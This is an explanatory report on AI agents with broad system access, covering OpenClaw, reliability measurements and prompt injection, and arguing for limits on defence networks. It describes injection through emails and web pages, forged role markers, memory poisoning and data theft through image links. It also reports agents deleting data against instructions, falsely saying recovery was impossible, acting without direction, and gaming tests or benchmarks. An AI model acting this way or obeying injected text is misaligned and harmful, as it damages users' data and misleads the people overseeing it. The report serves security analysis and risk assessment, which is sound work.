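# AI agents with broad system access: security risks, reliability, and the case for restricting them on defence networks

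## What an AI agent is, what access it can be given, and how defence networks are divided

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions and ordinary software to carry them out. A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text, and on its own it can only take in text and produce more. A chatbot shows that output to a person. An agent's software searches the output for requests to open a file, run a command or send an email, carries them out, and feeds the results back to the model so it can choose the next step. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

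Programmers took up AI agents early, and other people have since given agents access to their mailboxes, calendars and whole computers. Military offices have much the same paperwork as other offices, so they have similar reasons to want help with it. They also hold information that foreign governments work hard to obtain, on networks that separate material by sensitivity. Whether an agent belongs on such a network depends on what it can do there, which depends at least as much on the accounts and permissions people give it as on the quality of the model.

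### The agent loop

The software around the model is the harness. It supplies the model's tools, memory and permissions, and it runs the following cycle.

1. A message from the user, or a timer, starts the agent. The harness assembles a text for the model: standing instructions, the request, any earlier conversation, and a description of each tool on offer.
2. The model returns text. This may be a finished answer, or it may contain a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and the details it needs (the file to read, say, or the command to run).
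3. The harness checks the call against its permission rules and, if they allow it, executes the call.
4. The harness adds the result to the running record, known as the context, and sends the record back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call or the run hits a limit on steps or spending.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, gives the example of a request to fix failing software tests. The model first requests a test run, which the harness carries out, returning three failures. The model then requests the two relevant files. On the third turn it requests an edit and a second run of the tests, which now pass. On the fourth it reports that they pass, and the loop ends. A cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped the run before the edit, but there is no cap unless the programmer sets one.

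The model acts on the computer only through the harness, so the same model can be harmless in one harness and able to empty a bank account in another. If the harness refuses an action, the run continues. The model receives the rejection as text and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The user may see little of this exchange. Pirch and colleagues point out that the settings of the harness and the messaging channel determine how much of the record reaches the user, and that the intermediate steps can contain sensitive data.

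### OpenClaw as an example

OpenClaw is a free, open-source harness that turns a language model into a personal assistant. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay. The project then went through three other names, dropping one after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. By early March, about 247,000 users of GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, had starred the project. By May the count had passed 360,000, which Pirch and colleagues rank as the sixth highest on the site. A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, so these figures measure attention better than use. The project's list of known vulnerabilities also grew quickly.

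The program runs continuously on the owner's computer or a rented server. Its central process, the gateway, connects the agent to messaging services, so the owner can text it as they would a colleague. OpenClaw's supported services include WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, iMessage, Slack and Signal. The model usually runs elsewhere. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) names models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek among those OpenClaw can call. Unless the owner runs a model locally, whatever the agent reads is sent to the computers of the company that hosts the model, which matters much more for a government file than for a shopping list.

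In an example from Pirch and colleagues, the owner asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness looks up the owner's location in its memory files and lists the weather and spreadsheet tools for the model. The model requests the forecast, receives it, and then requests a file containing the figures. This task needs very little access, but to be useful across a working day, OpenClaw needs a paid key to the model, login credentials for the owner's other services, the owner's files, and add-on software that links it to outside services. Users have set it up to control household devices, configure services and trade shares.

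Two features distinguish OpenClaw from a chatbot with a few added tools. It keeps notes in text files between sessions, so a recorded preference or mistake can affect what it does in later sessions. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists persistence, the saving of the session to disk, as the final stage. OpenClaw also runs on a schedule, so a timer can start the loop when nobody is at the keyboard.

Owners extend the agent with skills. A skill is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, a description, and instructions in plain language. OpenClaw's *Skills* includes a sample that instructs the model to use an image tool when the user asks for an image. The folder can also hold scripts. Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, the project's public registry, and Pirch and colleagues counted more than a million skills across marketplaces. They also note that the model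 reads a skill's instructions and chooses tool calls as it goes rather than following a fixed procedure, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different days. OpenClaw agents can even write and revise their own skills, so an earlier inspection may not cover the skills an agent is using now.

### A ladder of access

An AI agent's access is easier to think about as a series of levels, each including the powers of those below it, than as a single decision.

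| Rung | What it newly permits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | The model answers questions; a person has to carry out anything it suggests |
| Reading chosen files | The harness can copy the contents of those files into the model's context |
| Writing in one folder | The agent can create, change and delete files in that folder with no person in between |
| Acting with the user's whole account | The agent can run programs, open whatever the user can open, and send messages in the user's name |
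| Acting as administrator | The agent can install software, alter other people's accounts, and change security settings and logs |

Chat carries some risk, but a person has to follow the bad advice for it to cause harm. Read access leaves the files unchanged but sends their contents to wherever the model runs. If the agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, it can send part of a file out inside a web request. An outside connection therefore affects the risk at every level of access, and a read-only agent with internet access may be a greater threat to secret information than an agent that can write files but has no outside connection.

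Writing in one folder is the first rung on which an error damages something directly. OpenClaw has a workspace folder, but in its April 2026 documentation it warned that a tool call containing a full file path can reach the rest of the disk unless the owner turns on the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. The sandbox was off by default, so an owner could easily believe the agent was on the third rung, limited to one folder, when it was on the fourth.

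On the fourth rung, the agent acts under the user's identity. A mail server or shared drive that receives a valid login generally cannot tell whether the person or the program is using it. OpenClaw's security documentation of May 2026 lists what an assistant at this level can do: run any command, read and write files, use network services, and message anyone if the owner has connected WhatsApp. By default at that time, the assistant ran commands on the owner's machine without requesting approval. OpenClaw defended this default as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". That argument is reasonable for a hobbyist with a spare laptop, but much weaker for an employee whose account gives access to the employer's files.

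Administrator access differs from lower levels of access because the administrator controls the limits on access. An administrator's account can often switch off the monitoring software or erase the central log, which an ordinary account normally cannot do. In a large organisation, it may also give control of thousands of machines.

"Broad access" means the top two rungs: authority close to that of the user or the administrator. The opposing principle, least privilege, holds that a program should get only the authority its current task needs, and it is old and uncontroversial in computer security. OpenClaw itself advises starting with the smallest access that works and widening it from there. By late 2026 OpenClaw's *Security* guide offered separate profiles for an agent with no file or command access, a read-only agent and an agent with full access, which roughly match some of the rungs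 on this ladder. The same guide described the standard settings as conservative. It said that on an ordinary installation the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, and most channels answer a stranger's message with a pairing code. Those settings control who can talk to the agent, but they do little to limit what it can do for someone who has got through, or after it has read hostile content.

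### Authority, authorisation and three kinds of failure

An agent's authority is everything it can technically do with its accounts, credentials and permissions. Its authorisation is what somebody has permitted it to do. If a user with a full account asks an agent to tidy the downloads folder, the agent has the authority to delete the user's tax records even though it isn't authorised to touch them.

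Organisations can narrow this gap only by cutting an agent's authority, and a written rule does not do that. OpenClaw keeps standing instructions in text files, where an owner can add "never delete anything without asking". Pirch and colleagues describe such files as suggestions to the model that later text in the context can override. OpenClaw itself calls written guardrails "soft guidance only" and relies on tool policies, approval prompts, sandboxes and lists of permitted senders for enforcement. Even a technical control may cover less than its name implies. An owner can hide the email skill from an agent, for example, but OpenClaw warns that hiding a skill does not restrict the command line. The agent can still use email if it can run commands and the login is still on the machine.

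Sharing an agent widens the gap further, because every colleague who can message it can use its permissions, whatever their own rank or clearance. For example, a clerk who cannot open the personnel files may be able to ask the agent to open them.

Harm can come about in three ways, and the remedies differ.

- The agent errs. A user asks it to delete drafts more than a year old, the model misreads the date format, and the harness deletes this month's work. The deletion was authorised in kind and wrong in execution.
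- An outsider steers it. Wang and colleagues give the case of an agent that is summarising a web page containing hidden text, which tells it to disclose information from its context. The model receives the page and the user's request as text in the same record, and may act on the wrong one. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
- It exceeds its authorisation unprompted. In February 2026 a computer science student, Jack Luo, said that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on a dating platform and begun screening matches without his explicit direction. Luo had told the agent to explore its capabilities and connect to platforms made for agents, so one could argue about how far it overstepped. Vague permission makes this kind of failure hard even to identify.

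A more accurate model should make fewer errors, but accuracy alone will not stop it from following instructions on a hostile web page. Filtering out hostile text will not stop an agent from going too far on its own. Reducing an agent's authority limits the damage from all three problems, though it prevents none of them. This is why so much of the argument about agents is about access.

### The Pentagon's networks

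The US military divides its computer networks by how sensitive their information is. NIPRNet, the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network, carries everyday unclassified work such as email, personnel matters and logistics, and it connects to the public internet through monitored gateways. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries information classified up to secret, including much operational planning. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries top-secret material and mainly supports intelligence work.

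NIPRNet is an unclassified network, but it holds a great deal of controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government may handle and share only under set rules. CUI includes medical records, export-controlled technical data and some details of military supply. One such document may reveal little, but a few thousand searched and summarised together may reveal a lot, and this is the work people want agents to do. An agent that sends CUI from NIPRNet to a commercial model the government has not approved for that purpose breaks the rules, even if there is no attacker and nothing has malfunctioned.

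An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted ones. SIPRNet and JWICS are separated from the open internet, but the common description of them as air-gapped is slightly too strong, because guarded transfer systems and removable media move data between classification levels. In 2008, malicious code from an infected flash drive spread through both classified and unclassified military systems. If an agent is used on a network separated from the internet, its model has to run inside that network, and an outside attacker has no live channel for giving it instructions or collecting results. The agent can still make mistakes such as misreading a date, and documents brought into the network can still contain hostile text.

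Before a system operates on any of these networks, a designated official is supposed to examine its risks and formally accept them, a step known as security authorisation or an "authorisation to operate". The official approves the system, in a described configuration, for use on a network. This does not settle whether an agent is authorised to take a particular action, such as deleting a particular folder for a particular officer. Approval also works best for software that stays as described, whereas an agent that can install skills, write new ones and carry notes from one task to the next can change after it is approved.

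## How agents fail on consequential tasks without an attacker

An official deciding whether to approve an agent will probably look first at its accuracy, the share of test tasks it completes, but also needs to know how predictable and how serious its failures are. Suppose two agents each process 90% of expense claims correctly. Agent A gets every domestic claim right and every foreign-currency claim wrong. Agent B gets one claim in ten wrong, with no discernible pattern. The office can manage Agent A's errors by sending foreign-currency claims to a person, but somebody has to check every claim Agent B processes. The accuracy figure would also be 90% whether the errors were small overpayments or emptied accounts.

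Reliability covers how consistently and predictably an agent succeeds and how bad its failures are, which average performance doesn't show. It is a separate problem from security. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to a request for information, points out that agents fail "even without adversaries".

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, is the most systematic work so far on measuring the problem. It examines how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making treat reliability, and divides reliability into four parts.

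- Consistency: does the agent get the same outcome when it repeats a task under the same conditions?
- Robustness: does it still succeed if a tool times out, a date arrives in another format, or the user words the request differently?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence show when it is likely to fail?
- Safety, in a narrow sense: how often does it break the rules of the task, and how much harm follows when it does?

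To measure consistency of outcome, the researchers run each task several times, take the success rate p, and compute (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Over many runs, Agent A would score 1 and Agent B 0.64, although their accuracy is identical. The score drops quickly once results vary, and four successes in five runs give only 0.36. Because an agent that always fails also scores 1, the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

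### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds, cancellations and changed bookings. Because 24 of its 50 airline tasks were faulty, the researchers used only the other 26.

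Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's randomness setting at zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers then reworded each instruction in five ways, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats that the tools used. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. A separate language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious any breach was.

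Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Consistency varied much less, with the agent at 16.7% accuracy and another at 71.1% both scoring 0.72. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* lists that recent model's consistency as 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, so a buyer who saw only the better result would overestimate its consistency. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes an audit harder even when the result is correct.

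Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but rewording the request caused more trouble. When given paraphrased instructions, the worst agent kept only 76% of its accuracy and the best kept 96%. This weakness is odd because a database outage would trouble an office worker much more than reading "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Having a person review only the doubtful cases works only if an agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Discrimination measures this as the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and the most accurate agent in the table, with 80.0% accuracy, scored 0.54. Users who checked only the answers it was unsure about would catch hardly more of its errors than if they checked the same number at random.

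Safety scores were high, but averages describe rare, serious harm poorly. One agent scored 0.97 out of 1 even though it broke a rule in about 6% of its tasks, with breaches of roughly medium severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a high average. They note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

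The study has limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of office work, the researchers used only one harness for each, and the language model that judges safety can be wrong. They also had to fix two problems with their measurements. The consistency formula in their preprint gave zero to every task on which an agent's results varied at all, and they corrected it after four readers noticed the error. On GAIA, agents had been able to find the answers in a file on the test machine or on websites that hosted them. The published results incorporate both fixes.

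The overall reliability score, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, makes progress look slower than it was on the parts that improved. The score is the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness, and 12 of the 15 agents already scored at least 0.92 for robustness, so a third of it had almost no room to rise.

### Compounding error

A benchmark task may take a dozen tool calls, while a day's work may take hundreds. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ.

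| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same arithmetic applies to repeated jobs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all of eight independent runs (0.9⁸). Researchers call the chance that all k attempts succeed pass^k, and distinguish it from pass@k, the chance that at least one does. For this agent, pass@k over eight attempts is practically 100%, which is enough for a programmer who can test them and keep one that works. Pass^k is the relevant measure for a payroll office that runs the agent every month, because it needs every run to succeed.

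These sums assume independence, and real agents depart from it in two ways.

An agent that reads the result of each step can notice and repair some of its errors. If it gets 1% of steps wrong but repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1% a step, and its chance of completing 100 steps without a lasting error rises from 37% to 90%. The Princeton results suggest that agents often make such repairs, since most of them kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed. But a failed tool usually returns an error message, whereas a wrong assumption by the model does not. Some errors also cannot be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

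Errors also cluster on particular tasks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR normally has an agent attempt each task six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, the agent would succeed in all six on only about one task in 64.

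Retrying therefore helps with the third of tasks that had mixed results, but not with the third on which the agent always fails. A second copy of the same model is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it tends to repeat the first copy's errors. If three copies are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right on 97% of yes-or-no questions. If all three make the same errors, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and the extra copies add expense without improving accuracy. An organisation that runs one model in a thousand offices may also see the same error in all of them on the same day, which would be unusual if a thousand clerks did the work.

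Clustering also affects how many tasks an agent completes in all eight of eight runs. For an agent with 90% average accuracy, that share can range from 43%, if every task carries the same risk of failure, to 90%, if the same tasks always fail. Testers need to run each task repeatedly to find where a particular agent falls in that range.

### Time horizons at different success rates

METR's best-known measure relates success to the length of a task. It pays skilled professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. Both describe how hard a task is for a person, and neither is the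 time for which an agent can work alone. METR's measurements for models released in 2026 include these:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (March) | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April) | probably at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 |

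A model that completes half of the tasks that take a person twelve hours may reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about an hour. The ranking of models also changes with the success rate used. Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so someone who needs reliable work on short tasks would have reason to prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Even at an 80% success rate, one task in five fails. In a January 2026 note from METR (2026), one of the method's main authors wrote that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially when failures are serious or hard to detect. METR publishes no 99% horizon. Extending the fitted curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 and nearly four minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these numbers come from the shape of the curve and are unreliable. According to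 the note, measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Simple probability gives a similar number, since an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure.

METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its suite has too few long tasks. It fits the whole curve with two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate and can fall when a model gets better at very hard tasks. The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% although the model was the same.

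The tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have answers that a program can mark. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. An office agent that clicks through old forms might therefore do far worse than the table suggests.

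Outside analysts have tested METR's statistics. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is thus much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that this hardly changed how fast horizons double. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's figures are therefore better evidence of a trend than of what any one model can do.

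In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported on the coding agents its own researchers use. It said it now had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range. OpenAI concluded that agents still need "significant human steering", and that they need more of it as tasks get harder.

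A researcher may intervene because they have changed their mind, not because the agent needs help. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to sort the sessions and left out those with an unclear outcome. Still, the users were experts working with their own company's models on tasks they understood, and a success rate that includes their help will be too high for an agent that works unattended.

### How individual failures happen

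Test scores show how often agents fail but little of what those failures look like. The public cases below are based mostly on accounts published by the affected users, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The simplest failure is a lost instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the context nears that limit, many harnesses compact it by replacing older messages with a summary. If the summary omits "ask me before deleting anything", the model chooses its next step without that instruction.

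In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting email belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. By her account, she had told it to suggest which messages to delete or archive and to wait for her approval, and it had done so for weeks on a small test inbox. She attributed the failure to the harness compacting the context when the agent worked on her real inbox, which was much bigger. She wrote that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. The story, including the diagnosis, rests on her own posts, so it is credible but not established. Compaction is an ordinary feature of such software, though, and the small inbox never triggered it, so the successful trial was little evidence that the agent would work safely on the real one.

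Agents also make wrong assumptions about the system they are working on. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move some files into a new folder. He later published the session. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed and the model carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist can rename the file to the folder's name, so each file overwrote the last. Every command was reasonable if the folder existed, but listing the folder's contents would have exposed the mistake before any data was lost.

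Some commands do their damage in one step. The best-documented case is also from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose service writes and hosts software. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it still ran a command that wiped the production database, the live one the application depended on. Lemkin posted screenshots, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

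Rabanser and colleagues open their paper with the Replit incident, an unapproved purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They note that internal assessments had rated all three systems as capable. In the Replit case, a wrong command could affect live data because the agent's account had access to it. Replit's remedies included separating development databases from production ones, which reduced the agent's access instead of relying on it to follow instructions more carefully.

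The Replit agent also gave a false report. Lemkin wrote that, after the deletion, it told him he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. He tried anyway, and it worked. Nothing public establishes that the agent intended to deceive him, although The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*, a blog post about the Princeton study, calls its claim a lie. A model can state confidently that recovery is impossible without having checked. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model asked to explain itself produces another plausible text, so the record of commands is better evidence of what happened.

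False reports of success are harder to spot because nobody looks for a problem. The agent loop itself doesn't compare the model's final message with the state of the files. The model may write that all tests pass when it ran only some of them or altered one to make it pass.

Evaluators have to check their own results for a similar problem. METR searches its runs for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, and has several people review the suspicious ones. Researchers at Princeton University found many cases on the GAIA benchmark in which agents went straight to a website that listed the answers. The scoring program would have recorded each correct copied answer as a success. A manager who reads only an agent's closing summary has less information than these evaluators, who keep the full record and know the right answer.

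### Whether newer models solve the problem

Most of the incidents above involved models that are now old, so a defender of agents can fairly ask why we should judge today's systems by them. Progress has been fast. METR published its latest evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the title summarises the general finding. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

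Reliability at a fixed task length has also improved. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 10 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, 14 months later, it was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 19 times as long. The 50% horizon grew at least 16-fold over the same period. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend. The growth in both horizons is the best evidence that reliability improves with capability, although METR uses one curve for both, which makes them more likely to move together.

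The Princeton study breaks the question down further, and its answer is mixed.

| Measure | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Calibration (whether 80% confidence means 80% success) | Clear improvement |
| Obeying the rules of the task | Clear improvement; serious breaches rare but still present |
| Coping with tool faults and changed formats | Already near the maximum for most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
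| Same outcome on repeated runs | Little improvement |
| Discrimination (more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones) | Better on τ-bench; flat on GAIA, and worse for some recent models |

An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly between its successes and failures. If it reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify the 20% it got wrong.

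The latest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were much more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can find more routes to a solution and so vary more from run to run. If so, some inconsistency comes from the same flexibility that makes these models useful. The tests stop at models from mid-2026 and exclude Claude Opus 4.8, which came out too late to be included, so they don't show how the newest models behave.

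Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy as long as agents still make mistakes. Some people argue that this is pointless because a good enough model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy is consistent by definition, but answer that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The objection is stronger for narrow jobs, where an agent might come close to perfection within a few years. But an agent with 99.9% accuracy would still fail a thousand times in a million transactions, and the organisation would need to know whether those failures were misspelt names or lost records.

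Progress also depends on whether anyone can check the work. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's November tests included tasks needing judgement. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Much office work is similar, since no program can mark a briefing note right or wrong.

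One reading of internal company data supports the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied. Naam is a commentator interpreting a few months of one company's figures, and he still calls the capabilities impressive. But his comparison suggests that buyers should give less weight to benchmark trends when estimating how soon an agent could handle unstructured work alone.

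How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its output before it is used. Coding assistants became popular while they were still unreliable because programmers could read a suggestion before using it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working alone. They recommend that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its sandbox, then retest it periodically because the databases, tools and file formats it works with change.

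## How text an agent reads can take control of it

An otherwise reliable agent can still harm its owner if it follows someone else's instructions. In a prompt injection, those instructions are in text the agent reads, and the outsider who wrote them needs no password or other access to the agent. If the agent reads email, an outsider can send it instructions knowing only the address.

### A message written to the assistant

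Suppose Maria asks an assistant to summarise her ten unread emails. Nine are ordinary, but in the tenth a stranger asks any assistant reading the mailbox to end its summary with a recipe for lemon cake.

1. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, Maria's request and a description of the mail tool.
2. The model returns a tool call asking for the unread mail.
3. The harness fetches the ten emails and adds their text to the context.
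4. The model receives the whole record, with Maria's request near the top and the stranger's near the bottom, and writes a summary. If the injection works, the summary ends with a recipe for lemon cake.

Every part of the software has worked normally. The mail server delivered a message, the harness fetched it with Maria's login, and the model produced text that fitted what it had received. The recipe does no harm, and Maria would notice it. But if the assistant can also send email, the stranger could ask in the same way for a copy of one of the other nine messages.

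Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the model. Jailbreaking is a different problem, in which the user tries to get round the developer's rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two often ignore prompt injection because they think the worst it can do is make a chatbot say something embarrassing.

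An injection can also affect an agent's later sessions. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that do this by getting a rule written into the agent's long-term memory. Maria's assistant could therefore keep acting on the stranger's email after she deletes it.

### Why the model has no dependable mark to go by

A language model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The harness marks where the standing instructions end, where the user's turn begins and where a tool result starts, and developers train models to give the user's turn more weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces them. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that imitate the markers, so that part of a web page looks like part of the user's request. A harness can strip out counterfeit markers, but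 it can't strip out every sentence that reads like an instruction, because Maria's ordinary mail is full of such sentences.

Developers also cannot simply train a model to ignore all instructions in documents. Maria might ask the assistant to fill in a form by following the notes at the top, or to do what her manager asks in an email. Whether the assistant should act on a sentence depends on who wrote it and what Maria wanted, and both are hard to judge from the text.

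Programmers have met a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. Many early websites built each command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed into a form, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could read or change the database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with blanks and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database treats that text as a value even if it looks like a command.

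Developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), although many security professionals expect a cure like the one for SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no separate place for untrusted text. Developers can train a model to favour instructions or highlight which text is data, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between the two. David C, a technical director at the centre, also worries that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL. Safer defaults came only after a decade of break-ins.

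This argument concerns what kind of protection is possible, not how often attacks succeed. People also have no built-in mechanism that reliably separates instructions from data, yet offices manage even though staff sometimes fall for fraudulent emails. A model that resisted nearly every attack might be good enough for many jobs. However, an attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others, whereas a fraud that fools one clerk may fail on the next.

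### The confused deputy

Computer security called this sort of mistake a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, recorded statistics about its own use. So that it could save them, the staff gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The user did not have permission to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

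A deputy here is a program that acts for someone else. The compiler was confused because it held both its own authority and the user's, with no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy considered checking for the name of the billing file, which would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory, which would block legitimate requests. As the staff added rules and exceptions, the conditions for opening a file came to need fourteen logical operators.

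His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no access to the billing file has no capability for it, so they can't give one to the compiler.

Maria's assistant is in much the same position as the compiler, because it holds her authority over the mailbox and a stranger tells it how to use it. Hardy could identify the part of the compiler that wrote debugging output and tie it to the user's permissions, but a model has no equivalent part. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", and advises designers to limit its actions with ordinary code instead of relying on it to recognise hostile text.

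David C likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Maria's assistant would then lose permission to send mail as soon as it opened the stranger's message, since she would never let a stranger send mail from her account. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, he writes, that system may not be a good use of a language model.

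### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

An assistant that can read and send Maria's mail has all three. Some ways of sending data out are easy to overlook. When a program loads an image from the web, it sends the image's address to a server, and that address can contain stolen text. A link in the summary can send out stolen text in the same way if Maria clicks it.

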